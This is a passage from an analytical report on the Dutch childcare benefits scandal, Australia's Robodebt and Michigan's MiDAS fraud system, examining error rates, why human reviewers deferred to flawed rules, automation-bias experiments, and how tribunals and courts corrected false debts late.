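Toeslagen could refuse a payment plan based on what a parent could afford if it decided that the debt had arisen through "intent or gross negligence". That decision should have depended on what the parent knew and did. Accounts of the scandal commonly report that Toeslagen instead based it largely on the size of the debt, applying the label to parents who had to repay more than €3,000, without assessing them individually.

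Debt size was an especially poor test of gross negligence because the "all or nothing" rule inflated debts. In the example, it turned a debt of €250 into one of €10,000, well above the reported threshold, so the parent could be labelled grossly negligent.

The label hurt poorer families most. Applicants whom the risk classification model selected for childcare checks had an average annual income of €14,948, so a €10,000 debt would have taken about two-thirds of a year's income. Repaying it over two years would have taken about €417 a month, a third of that income. Parents with the label could not get a repayment plan based on their means, which would have set a lower amount.

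### The duty to report correctly

All three agencies could fairly answer that claimants had always had to report their circumstances correctly. Glenn considered it "entirely reasonable and appropriate" for DHS to ask people to explain discrepancies, and pointed out that DHS had always asked recipients to collect information about their income. In Michigan, Cahoo accepted that she was supposed to check her messages, and Mendyk accepted that she was supposed to keep her address up to date.

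But someone who reported correctly in 2011 has fulfilled that duty, even if they cannot prove it in 2016. Mr S lost his case at first because he did not know that DHS wanted his annual income broken down by fortnight. Reporting correctly was also difficult because, as the royal commission noted, earnings could be irregular and pay periods often did not match the fortnights Centrelink used.

The law required more than an unexplained discrepancy before DHS could demand money. In LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, Townsend said Centrelink had to be satisfied that a person had improperly received the benefit "in that fortnight". If the recipient didn't respond, Centrelink still lacked the fortnightly information missing from the annual total.

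Silence is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are more likely to stay silent than people who do not. Suppose DHS writes to 1,000 people, of whom 200 owe money, and 60 per cent of each group fail to reply. Of the 600 people who stay silent, 120 owe money, which is 20 per cent, the same proportion as among all 1,000.

If 80 per cent of the people who owe money stay silent, compared with 60 per cent of the others, then 160 of the 640 silent people, or 25 per cent, owe money. The other 480 would face a default decision despite owing nothing. These figures are illustrative, but silence would have to be far more common among people who owed money before an agency could justify treating it as proof.

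The agencies did need a way to stop people from keeping overpayments by ignoring letters, but they could have gone to the employer, as DHS officers used to do. Michigan has since written a similar requirement into law. For benefit years beginning on or after 1 May 2017, the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 421.54* requires the UIA to have the employer's weekly wage information to establish fraud based on unreported earnings. The agency's quarterly averages lacked this evidence. It must still show that the claimant acted knowingly.

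The case for making claimants prove their entitlement is strongest in the Netherlands, where the benefit covered a specific expense and parents were best placed to prove that they had paid it. If a parent could not show that she had used any childcare, Toeslagen had good reason to reclaim the money. But the duty to prove costs does not justify cancelling the benefit for a parent who had proved €11,700 of her costs because of a €300 gap.

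## Whether human involvement reduced errors, and why officers deferred

Michigan comes closest to a direct test of whether human involvement prevented wrong accusations. The UIA re-examined fraud findings made with and without staff involvement, and it reversed a much larger share of those MiDAS had made alone. But staff and MiDAS probably handled different kinds of cases, and the findings involving staff were often wrong too.

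### Michigan's reversal rates

In late 2016 the UIA finished re-examining 22,427 of the findings that MiDAS had auto-adjudicated. It reversed 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had also re-examined 14,454 findings with some staff involvement. It upheld 7,582 and reversed 6,872 (47.5 per cent). Associated Press (2017) reported the rate as about 44 per cent, which does not match the agency's counts.

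In August 2017, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency released the final totals for 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) adds the total number of reversals.

| Group | Findings re-examined | Findings reversed | Reversal rate |
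|---|---|---|---|
| Computer only, reviewed in 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Final count: decided by computer | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Final count: referred to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| Final count: all | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

Between the two counts, the computer-only group grew by about 17,800 cases, while the staff-assisted group shrank from about 28,000 to 22,589. The agency did not explain the change when it announced the totals. It may have moved about 5,400 cases from the staff-assisted group to the computer-only group and added about 12,400 that it had not counted before.

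If the final computer group includes everything from the 2016 review, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the cases it added to that group. The 93 per cent figure therefore comes from an unusually bad batch, and 85 per cent better represents the computer's findings as a whole.

The estimated share of accusations that involved a person also depends on which figures are used. MiDAS decided fewer than half of the cases alone according to the earlier figures, but 64 per cent according to the final ones. The final figures fit the agency's later admission, reported in Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020), that most cases ran from start to finish without human review.

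Later accounts sometimes combine figures from different counts. In *Code and Consequences*, a law review article on all three schemes, Gilman (2026) writes that MiDAS accused over 40,000 people without human involvement and that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong. The 93 per cent rate comes from the first 22,427 cases, a much smaller group.

A similar figure, 92 per cent, comes from appeals. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8 per cent of appeals had ended with the fraud finding affirmed. People who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't, so this rate cannot be applied to all the fraud findings.

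The August totals leave out 4,955 findings that had already gone through appeals. If claimants had won all of these, the overall reversal rate would rise from 70 to 72 per cent, and if they had lost all of them, it would fall to 65 per cent. Either way, the agency could not support most of the findings.

### What the Michigan gap leaves open

The difference between 85 and 44 per cent would measure the effect of staff only if the two groups of cases had been alike, and the UIA did not assign cases at random. *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes the staff-assisted cases as ones that had later included "contact with the claimant". A case in which the claimant had replied contained more evidence than one in which the questionnaire had gone to an old address.

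A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 90 per cent of fraud findings based on an unanswered questionnaire are wrong, and 30 per cent of those based on an answer are wrong, whoever makes the decision. The computer decides 1,000 cases and staff decide another 1,000:

- Computer: 900 unanswered and 100 answered. Wrong findings: 810 + 30 = 840, or 84 per cent.
- Staff: 250 unanswered and 750 answered. Wrong findings: 225 + 225 = 450, or 45 per cent.

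Staff make no difference in this example, yet the mix of cases produces almost the same gap as in the final count. If investigators instead received the more difficult cases, the comparison would understate how much they helped.

The UIA was also judging its own work. It was under pressure from Congress and the federal Department of Labor, and a court settlement required it to review its automated findings. Reviewers may have found it easier to reverse a discredited computer's findings than a colleague's. If so, the 44 per cent figure might be too low.

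The UIA reversed findings based on quarterly averages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and it said employers were often hard to persuade. An employer's silence now counted in the claimant's favour, so a reversal did not establish innocence, and some of the people cleared may have worked in the disputed weeks. The reversal rate therefore measures how often the UIA had accused someone of fraud without being able to prove it, which was a serious error for an agency that imposed fourfold penalties.

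Even the boundary between the groups was unclear. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explains that MiDAS recorded an employee's name when a person moved a case from one stage to the next, and the word "batch" when the computer did.

In the case of Hyon Pak, one of the plaintiffs, an employee typed in Pak's handwritten answers from two years earlier and opened the fraud cases. About four hours later, "batch" changed their status from pending to closed. The employee's work only prepared the file for the computer to process. The UIA eventually reversed the findings.

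Employees also opened both cases against another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, and the computer then closed each within seconds. One finding credited her with wages of exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks from 5 April to 28 June 2014. An examiner who looked at the list should have suspected that somebody had divided a quarterly total by 13. The UIA demanded $24,530. Her case shows that nobody had tested the accusation, but it may have been true, since Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy.

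Michelle Davison's file had employees' names beside every stage but one. The UIA had sent its questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and its first decision came back as undeliverable. She then gave the agency her new address by phone. Two weeks later it sent a fraud finding there without resending the questionnaire. Davison won a late appeal in 2017. Staff did far more work on her case than on Pak's, but they did not make sure she knew about the accusation.

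Human involvement may well have prevented some false findings in Michigan, but the figures are not enough to determine how many. Referring a case to an investigator was still a weak safeguard, since the agency later reversed about 9,900 of the findings that investigators had handled.

### The disputed 20 per cent in Robodebt

Australia has no comparable pair of figures. The most often quoted number, a "20 per cent error rate" from early 2017, did not measure the share of debts that were wrong.

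Journalists commonly applied the 20 per cent figure to the 20,000 letters that DHS was sending each week. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) described reports of about 4,000 wrong debt notices a week. InnovationAus' *Calling time on robo-debt scheme* used 20 per cent as the estimated share of more than 220,000 letters that concerned nonexistent debts.

These letters asked people to explain a discrepancy and were not yet debt notices. Glenn objected that the 20 per cent were people who had received a letter, given an explanation and ended up with no debt. DHS had therefore cleared them before charging them anything. They still had to find old records and prove their case, a burden that fell on about 40,000 people if the rate held across all the letters.

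The 20 per cent figure does not measure the accuracy of the debts that DHS did raise. Of 1,000 people who received letters, about 200 would clear themselves and up to 800 would go on to a debt. The figure would be 20 per cent whether those debts were all right or all wrong. Mr S, whose debt of $3,777.43 later fell to zero, was initially among the people with debts. Critics were wrong to call the 20 per cent an error rate, but the true share of wrong debts may well have been higher.

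Glenn found the figure reassuring because it resembled the results of manual checks, in which 17.23 per cent of discrepancies in 2007-08 and 25.5 per cent in 2009-10 did not lead to a debt. The comparison is weaker than it looks for two reasons.

The older percentages came from a report on matching under the Data-matching Act of 1990, but DHS told Glenn that it did not match employment income under that Act. DHS had also already set aside the riskiest discrepancies for its officers, and Glenn noted that those left for the OCI might less often turn out to be debts. An equally careful process should therefore have cleared more people than before. The 2015 pilot is consistent with this: about 23 per cent of cases in targeted risk categories ended without a debt, compared with about 30 per cent across the whole pilot. A no-debt rate that stayed at 20 per cent on these remaining cases could mean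 that the OCI was failing to clear people who owed nothing.

The Senate committee that examined the scheme could not get a good estimate of the error rate either, because DHS denied that there were errors, according to The Register's *Oz senate committee says 'robo-debt' program was 'set up to fail'* (2017). The head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, blamed the system's failures largely on recipients not engaging, according to The Guardian's *Welfare recipients to blame for Centrelink debt system failures, Senate inquiry told* (2017).

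The disagreement was partly about what "accurate" meant. Glenn accepted that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that standard, Mr S's debt was accurate when DHS raised it, whether or not he owed the money, because the system had correctly averaged the only figure it had.

DHS could not say how many debts were too high because it had done no modelling and had stopped collecting the pay records that would have shown this. Averaging could also make a debt too small. At the simplified rates used earlier, someone who receives $700 in benefit every fortnight of the year and earns an undeclared $1,300 in each of two fortnights owes $600 for each of those two, or $1,200. Averaged over the year, the $2,600 in earnings comes to $100 a fortnight, which doesn't reduce the benefit, so the system finds no debt.

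Glenn suggested that DHS test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had not replied. At five hours a case, checking 500 debts against employers' records would have taken 2,500 hours, less than two officers' work for a year. With a random sample of that size, DHS could have estimated the share of overstated debts to within about four or five percentage points.

### Experiments on trust in algorithms

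A common explanation for poor human review is automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* applies this explanation to Australia. According to the article, officials found it easy to treat the system's output as certain because people dislike uncertainty and the system presented debts with no sign of doubt. The article offers this as one likely factor and presents no data on DHS staff.

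The most relevant experiments come from the Netherlands. In *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction of teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants who trusted machines too much would be expected to follow the algorithm more often than the expert.

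They did not. The first study, with 605 participants, found no evidence of automation bias, and neither did the second, with 904.

The second study also varied the teachers' ethnic background to test for "selective adherence", in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

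The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal became a major public issue. It again found no sign of automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, though the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, or have guessed what the study was about.

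These results count against the idea that officials generally defer to advice because it comes from a computer. They don't show that people review advice well, since participants could have trusted the algorithm and the expert equally but too much. The experiment also gave all participants evidence against the prediction and let them act on it, whereas a DHS officer often had no payslips to compare with the tax office figure and may have had a manager who wanted the case closed.

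In a later article, *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for research on the organisational and institutional challenges of algorithms in government as well as on cognitive biases. The three schemes support that call, because officials' working conditions explain more of what happened than their beliefs about computers do.

### Why Michigan's examiners accepted wrong findings

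The UIA's reasons for reversing the 6,872 staff-assisted findings are the best evidence of what went wrong in them. The case numbers in the table are calculated from the agency's percentages.

| Reason for reversal | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged quarterly wages | 72% | 4,948 |
| The agency reached the claimant and got new information | 15% | 1,031 |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 |
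| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 344 |
| The hearing office had sent the case back | 0.5% | 34 |

In the largest group, the rules seem to have caused the errors. CSG, the UIA's consultant, had recommended spreading earnings evenly when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. Staff who followed that policy would conclude that claimants had hidden wages even when they might not have. More time or less trust in MiDAS would not have helped much unless staff had also been willing to depart from the policy.

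Missing information explains most of the rest. The 15 per cent is especially awkward for the agency because it had said these cases involved contact with the claimant. Either staff had not really made contact the first time, or they had not asked about the point that mattered.

Some of the information was missing because the agency had lost or corrupted data when it moved old claims into MiDAS, according to internal records and appeal decisions obtained by the Detroit Free Press. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reprints the investigation. MiDAS accused Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, of fraud even though he had truthfully reported that he quit his job. At the hearing, the agency's representative confirmed his report and conceded that there had been no fraud.

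In another case, Nathan Gazza had faxed the agency a form, but it went into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read.

An examiner with access to both systems could have found Gazza's form in a few minutes. An examiner would have been less help with some of the converted claims. CSG reported in May 2014 that the original documents for these were often no longer available. In those cases the examiner needed the authority to drop the accusation for lack of evidence.

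Workload probably made matters worse. CSG noted that only two employees were working on the converted earnings cases, and by September 2014 tasks left over from the old system made up a third of the agency's workload. Overstretched staff might well have missed a fax or given up on reaching a claimant. But they would have applied quarterly averaging whatever their workload, because it was policy.

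There is little sign that examiners trusted the computer too much. CSG had complained that they were too reluctant to find fraud, but examiners who followed the logic trees could not act on that reluctance when a claimant had not answered.

In the Cahoo lawsuit, the two companies that had worked on MiDAS, FAST Enterprises and CSG, called auto-adjudication a "myth" and argued that human examiners had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. The judge thought the plaintiffs could still complain that the agency had taken their benefits without a fair process, even if employees had been involved at every step, because employees and MiDAS had reached the same result from the same logic trees.

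### Why DHS officers went along with averaging

In Australia, the timing of the bad debts suggests that their main cause was officers' obedience to instructions rather than their trust in the OCI. The problem began a year before the OCI, when DHS told officers to stop asking employers for pay records. During this interim process of 2015-16, officers averaged incomes by hand.

Many officers did not believe in the method. Colleen Taylor warned her superiors about false debts before the online system opened. Another compliance employee told the public sector union that DHS had launched the OCI without first showing it to the team, who could have pointed out many of the problems. The union's evidence appears in Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of the Senate committee's 2017 report.

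DHS also lowered the standard of evidence officers had to apply. Under its 2004 protocol for data matching, officers had to be satisfied that a recipient's information was "complete and accurate", and could contact the employer if it was not. The Senate committee pointed out that the 2017 protocol required only "sufficient" information and did not mention employers.

Officers lacked both information and permission to look for it. The tax office told the committee that 49.1 per cent of the income records it passed on in 2016 showed a full year's employment. Employers could leave out the actual dates, so an officer could not tell from the record alone which of these people had worked all year.

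Workload had a less direct effect. Because staff time was short, managers had told officers not to ask employers for records, and this instruction applied even to officers who had time to ask.

Automation bias may explain some individual mistakes. The officer who upheld Ms H's debt preferred the tax data to her documents, perhaps because a debt of $5,874.53 looks carefully calculated, or perhaps because the officer thought the rules required payslips. The record gives much stronger support to instructions and missing evidence as the reasons officers across the scheme raised false debts.

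### Why Dutch officials reached harsh decisions

Dutch officials decided every application that the risk classification model selected, so there is no comparison group of selected applications decided by computer alone. The most useful evidence is Dienst Toeslagen's own comparison between 500 childcare files that the model selected and 500 that officials checked because the benefit was large.

The shares of recognised victims were almost the same, at 29.2 per cent in the first group and 29.0 per cent in the second. If officials had been treating the model's selections as proof of wrongdoing, the first group should have fared noticeably worse. With samples of this size, the true difference could be five or six percentage points in either direction, so the study does not rule out a small effect. It also counted victims of the scandal, who may have been harmed by something other than the check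 in question.

Officials could not see the model's score, which makes automation bias even less likely. The "all or nothing" rule gives a simpler explanation, though officials may also have assumed that a selected parent must have done something wrong. Under that rule, a careful official would have found more small mistakes than a careless one, and so might have done more harm.

Selective adherence could have influenced the CAF investigations, where officials looked at the nationalities of groups of parents and then decided how suspicious the parents were. Both the suspicion and the bias would have come from people. The experiment shows that such a pattern is possible among Dutch participants, but not that it occurred in these investigations.

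### Algorithm or policy

Gilman argues that automation increased the number and scale of false fraud accusations. This is right about Michigan and Australia, where computers applied bad rules very quickly. MiDAS checked claims dating back to 2007. At its full rate, Australia's OCI sent as many letters in about five weeks as there had been cases in the whole interim process.

Her description of fraud detection algorithms as "black boxes" fits these two systems less well. Claimants could not see how MiDAS or the OCI worked, but the agencies could, because their own staff had written or approved the rules. DHS guidelines had included warnings about averaging for years. Both agencies could have prevented most of the false accusations by changing the policy, without otherwise changing the software. If they had kept the policy and gone back to manual work, they would have made fewer accusations,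 but the quality would have been just as poor.

The Dutch model was harder for officials to understand, yet it accounts for a smaller part of the harm. It had at some point selected about 5,500 recognised victims, equivalent to one in eight of the roughly 44,000 people who have received compensation. If 20,000 of those 44,000 were not victims, as NRC's sources claimed, but all of the 5,500 were, the share would rise to about 23 per cent. Both shares are approximate because the figures date from different years.

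Even these shares probably overstate what the model caused, because the parents it selected were not necessarily harmed by the selection. Without the model, Toeslagen would presumably have had its officials check other parents, and its study suggests that parents with large benefits would have fared about as badly. If the 500 files were typical, an extra risk of six percentage points across the roughly 26,000 childcare checks would come to fewer than 1,600 cases, though the true number could be zero.

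This calculation leaves out the model's indirect influence. Toeslagen gave the model's scores to the team that helped open CAF investigations, and a high score may have strengthened suspicion of parents whom the model never selected for a check. The victim counts don't show how often this happened.

The model had a clearer effect on which families Toeslagen checked. It selected single parents, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality far more often than their share of recipients would predict. A parent who lost a year's benefit over an unpaid €300 lost it because of the "all or nothing" rule, but if her nationality had raised her score, the model was part of the reason an official had opened her file.

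## Why appeals, ombudsmen and courts corrected errors so late

People with a false debt or fraud finding could challenge it outside the agency. Tribunal members, judges and ombudsmen had no savings targets, and they cleared many of the people who reached them. But an agency could accept a correction in one case and keep treating everyone else as before. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court upheld the harsh rule itself, so appealing usually made no difference.

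### Australia's tribunal rulings

A Robodebt recipient who disputed a debt first had to ask DHS to review its own decision. In *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*, Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), two lawyers who worked for Victoria Legal Aid, report that only 1.1 per cent of debts received a formal internal review. They write that DHS often diverted requests into an informal reassessment or refused to reconsider without payslips or bank statements. Many people who did get a formal review found that the review officer had averaged their income again.

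Elizabeth Bundy, who ran these internal reviews, told the royal commission that she had never read a 2017 tribunal finding that the debts were not legally enforceable (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). Some in DHS believed that officers could rely on tax office data when they couldn't reach an employer. Bundy conceded that the department's position had been "a flawed assumption" (The New Daily, *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt*, 2023).

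The next step was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could look at all the evidence and replace DHS's decision with its own. At its first tier, a member heard the recipient in private, without DHS present. This was meaningful review because the member could demand information from DHS, had time to consider the case and could cancel the debt.

On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, set aside a debt because averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) describes how Carney had first ordered DHS to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. DHS did not attend, and its written submissions skipped two of the questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful.

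Carney told DHS to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain. He ruled against averaging in four more cases that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

*Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) later set out the legal argument. A debt exists only if the Social Security Act creates one, and a mismatch between two income records is not enough. Centrelink must show an overpayment in particular fortnights. Carney compared using average annual income for this to dividing a year's rainfall by 26 to find how much fell in one fortnight. A 1984 Federal Court decision had already established that there is no debt if Centrelink does not produce enough evidence.

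Most of Carney's colleagues who considered averaging also rejected it. Kyrou, a judge who headed the tribunal when he gave his account, counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging as proof of income or debt, and about 114 that accepted it. The royal commission found that the members who made those 114 decisions, unlike Carney, had not considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful.

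### How DHS contained the rulings

The tribunal's first-tier decisions were not published, but DHS could have appealed to the second tier, where both sides had to appear and decisions were usually published. DHS's lawyers examined Carney's ruling and found no error of law and no grounds for appeal. If the ruling was right, DHS should have stopped averaging. Instead, it changed the debt in that case and continued to average other people's incomes, on the basis that not every tribunal member had rejected the method.

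Carney uses the American term "administrative non-acquiescence" for an agency's practice of obeying a ruling in one case while keeping the policy that the ruling rejected.

In May 2018, a DHS lawyer advised against challenging a ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole scheme. DSS discontinued the appeal in that case, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

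The commission doubted that DHS's real motive for not appealing was to spare recipients a second hearing, though that would have been a more sympathetic reason. It said DHS should in any case have weighed this concern against the need to settle whether a government programme was legal.

DHS also failed to tell the tribunal in later cases about the adverse rulings, and the commission considered this a breach of DHS's duty to litigate fairly. A tribunal member hearing a case in 2018 would not generally have known that colleagues had rejected averaging or that DHS had chosen not to appeal.

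By 2018 only one Robodebt appeal had reached a second-tier decision, and the recipient had brought it. DHS had already accepted a first-tier ruling that it must obtain the actual fortnightly figures, but the recipient still thought the debt was too high, according to Austaxpolicy.

In the same 2015-16 budget that introduced Robodebt, the government also cut off funding for the Administrative Review Council, which monitored the system for challenging official decisions and might have noticed the pattern. Kyrou thinks the council would probably have called publicly for an end to the scheme once the tribunal began ruling against it.

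Carney's appointment ended in September 2017. The commission did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. After leaving, he was free to publish his objections, and his 2018 article and another tribunal ruling led DSS to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August 2018 the firm's draft concluded that this kind of averaging was not permissible. DSS paid for the advice but never had it finalised, and the scheme continued for another 15 months.

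### What the Ombudsman left out

The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, could examine the whole system. He published his report in April 2017, a month after Carney's first ruling, but his office seems not to have known about the tribunal decisions.

Glenn had good reason to concentrate on the website, the letters and the telephone service. His office received 1,563 approaches about Centrelink in January 2017, up from 835 the previous July, and many people described problems with these services. He concluded that the debts were accurate given the information DHS had, and recommended ways to help recipients provide more information. But he did not examine whether the law allowed DHS to raise a debt when it had only an annual income total.

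The Commonwealth Ombudsman's project team came close to identifying the legal problem in a July 2017 paper. The team explained that the Act bases entitlement on fortnightly income, and that DHS had chosen to estimate debts by averaging income when it could have used its powers to calculate them exactly. Carney had started from the same facts, but he had asked whether an approximate debt was a debt in law.

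The royal commission criticised the Ombudsman's office for not obtaining legal advice and for leaving draft text about legality out of the report. DHS officials treated the report's contents as negotiable, and there was no evidence that anyone in the office had told them otherwise. A later inquiry found that officials had deliberately misled the office, which explains some of its failure. But Glenn's team already had the facts in the July paper, and a lawyer could have considered those without further help from DHS.

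Ministers and officials then used the report to defend the scheme. On 10 April 2017, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, tweeted that it showed the system "calculates debt accurately" (reproduced in Junkee's *An Independent Report Has Slammed Centrelink's “Deficient” Robo-Debt System*, 2017). He left out Glenn's condition that accuracy depended on the information available.

DHS went further in 2018, when its spokesman, Hank Jongen, said the Ombudsman had found that the system "meets all legislative requirements", according to a Guardian article copied in the AI Incident Database. Glenn had not examined whether it did. The commission later faulted the Ombudsman's office for failing to correct the public record.

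Meanwhile, the scheme grew. In a 2019 follow-up report, Michael Manthorpe, by then the Ombudsman, counted 136,722 reviews that ended in a debt between July 2016 and January 2017, and another 253,394 between February 2017 and October 2018. Nearly two-thirds of these debts came after the Ombudsman began investigating.

Manthorpe's investigation covered only whether DHS and DSS had carried out the earlier recommendations. He was encouraged that DHS now reduced or cancelled about 8 per cent of debts after hearing from the person, down from around 16 per cent. A mistake could affect that percentage only if the person contacted DHS, so the figure was a poor measure of errors among people who did not.

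DHS's attempt to review old penalties had the same weakness. It sent 114,653 people a letter or email about their right to a review, and 707 (0.6 per cent) requested one. In 2018, its first letters still did not properly explain that averaging could affect the size of the debt.

### Masterton and Amato

A Federal Court ruling could settle the legal question for the whole scheme, but lawyers needed a suitable client. Courts generally expect people to use the available appeals first, and most recipients who reached the tribunal with an averaged debt won there. Others had good reasons not to bring a case. Carney adds that welfare rights groups had the necessary expertise but risked their government funding if they campaigned too openly.

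Victoria Legal Aid's first test case concerned Madeleine Masterton. In June 2018 DHS had raised a debt of $3,725.04 against her, plus a penalty, for a period several years earlier when she was studying and working part-time. She sued in February 2019. Within a week DHS reduced the debt to $602.87. It later recalculated the debt without averaging and found that she owed nothing. The government then argued that the court had no dispute left to decide.

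This was non-acquiescence in court, since DHS could give up a few thousand dollars to avoid a ruling on a measure that the government had expected to save more than $1 billion. According to a 2023 parliamentary answer in Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, the government had done the same 76 other times. The answer came from Labor, which had strong reason to attack the previous government, but it also quotes legal advice on Masterton's case from March 2019 that warned of "wider legal risks" in relying only on averaged tax data.

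In June 2019 Victoria Legal Aid filed a second case, for Deanna Amato. She had worked for one employer throughout 2011-12, full-time until she began studying and casually after that. She received a student benefit for six fortnights from April to June 2012. Averaging spread her earlier full-time wages into those fortnights and overstated her income for that period almost fourfold.

DHS had sent eight letters to her old address. She learned of the debt only when the government took her tax refund of $1,709.87. Her lawyers put the debt at $3,215.38, although Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) gives $2,754.

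After Amato sued, DHS used its powers to get her pay records, as compliance officers used to do before raising a debt. It found that it had overpaid her by $1.48, which it waived. Documents later showed that, by DHS's own calculations, it had underpaid her by more than $480.

The government had taken Amato's refund and kept the money without a valid debt, so wiping out this debt did not undo everything. Her lawyers filed their arguments on 11 November 2019. On 19 November DHS stopped raising debts based only on averaging, and on 25 November the government conceded that her debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful. It agreed to pay her $92 in interest.

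Justice Davies made the orders two days later with both sides' agreement. The conclusion that Amato owed money assumed that she had earned the same amount each fortnight. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the judge wrote that "no probative material" supported this assumption. DHS did have Amato's own declarations, which were evidence against it.

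Carney had reached essentially the same conclusion two years and eight months earlier. The judge in the later class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), said the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes that passage.

### Appeals in Michigan

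In Michigan, many people learned that they had been accused only after the 30-day deadline to appeal had passed. Some found out when the state took their tax refund, which could be months after the deadline. The agency could accept a late challenge if the claimant had a good reason, but the law limited how late it could be.

Those who appealed in time had to wait for a hearing, and in April 2015 more than 26,000 cases were waiting. Many of these were probably ordinary disputes over benefits, but people accused of fraud waited in the same queue.

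Few people got a ruling. The UIA's final totals from August 2017 imply that only about 7 per cent of the fraud findings had gone through an appeal, although the agency itself reversed most of the others.

By the state auditor's count, only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. Losing that often was reason enough for the UIA to check a random sample of the findings that nobody had appealed, but a judge who cleared one claimant had no power to order this.

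In April 2015, the United Auto Workers union and several claimants challenged the procedure itself in a federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*. The UIA ended auto-adjudication that August, while the case was under way and the federal Department of Labor was also questioning its methods. The settlement, reached in early 2017, required the agency to review its automated findings. The lawsuit and federal scrutiny made the agency look at people who had never appealed, which the individual hearings had not done.

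### Bauserman and Cahoo

*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* began in a state court in September 2015, the month after auto-adjudication ended. Grant Bauserman and other claimants argued that the UIA had seized their tax refunds or wages without due process, which requires the state to give people notice and a fair chance to respond before taking their property.

The first dispute was over time limits. Michigan law gave people six months to notify the state of such a claim, and in 2017 an appeals court dismissed the case because it counted the six months from the agency's fraud notices. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019, holding that the six months began when the agency took the claimants' property. Bauserman and another plaintiff, Teddy Broe, had therefore sued in time, but a third, Karl Williams, had not.

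If the earlier ruling had stood, the agency could have sent a notice to an old address, waited six months and then taken the person's refund without facing a claim.

The harder question was whether the claimants could get damages, since no Michigan statute expressly allowed it. In 2022 the state Supreme Court ruled 4-3 that they could. It held that people may sue the state for damages for violating their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch or the legislature has already provided an adequate remedy. The dissenting justices thought only the legislature should create such a claim. The parties settled later that year.

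In the federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, the plaintiffs sued individual officials and the companies that had worked on MiDAS. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects public employees from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In January 2019 an appeals court refused to dismiss the due process claim against them. It reasoned that, if the plaintiffs' account was true, the agency had punished them without meaningful notice or a chance to be heard, which existing law clearly forbade. The officials were not immune merely because the decisions came from a new computer system.

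In that ruling, the appeals court assumed that the allegations were correct. In 2023, after the evidence had been gathered, the same court ruled that the remaining officials were immune. By then the plaintiffs needed to connect particular officials to what happened in particular cases, which was difficult because employees, managers and contractors had each handled part of the process. The plaintiffs in *Bauserman* avoided much of this difficulty because they sued the agency itself.

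Neither case stopped auto-adjudication, which had ended before *Bauserman* began. But *Bauserman* made future false findings more expensive for the state, because an agency that has to pay damages can no longer end a dispute by only refunding the money it took.

### How the Council of State upheld full recovery

Dutch parents could file an objection with Toeslagen, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State. Lower courts followed the Council's published decisions, so a good ruling could have protected thousands of families. For most of the 2010s, however, the Council's rulings harmed them instead.

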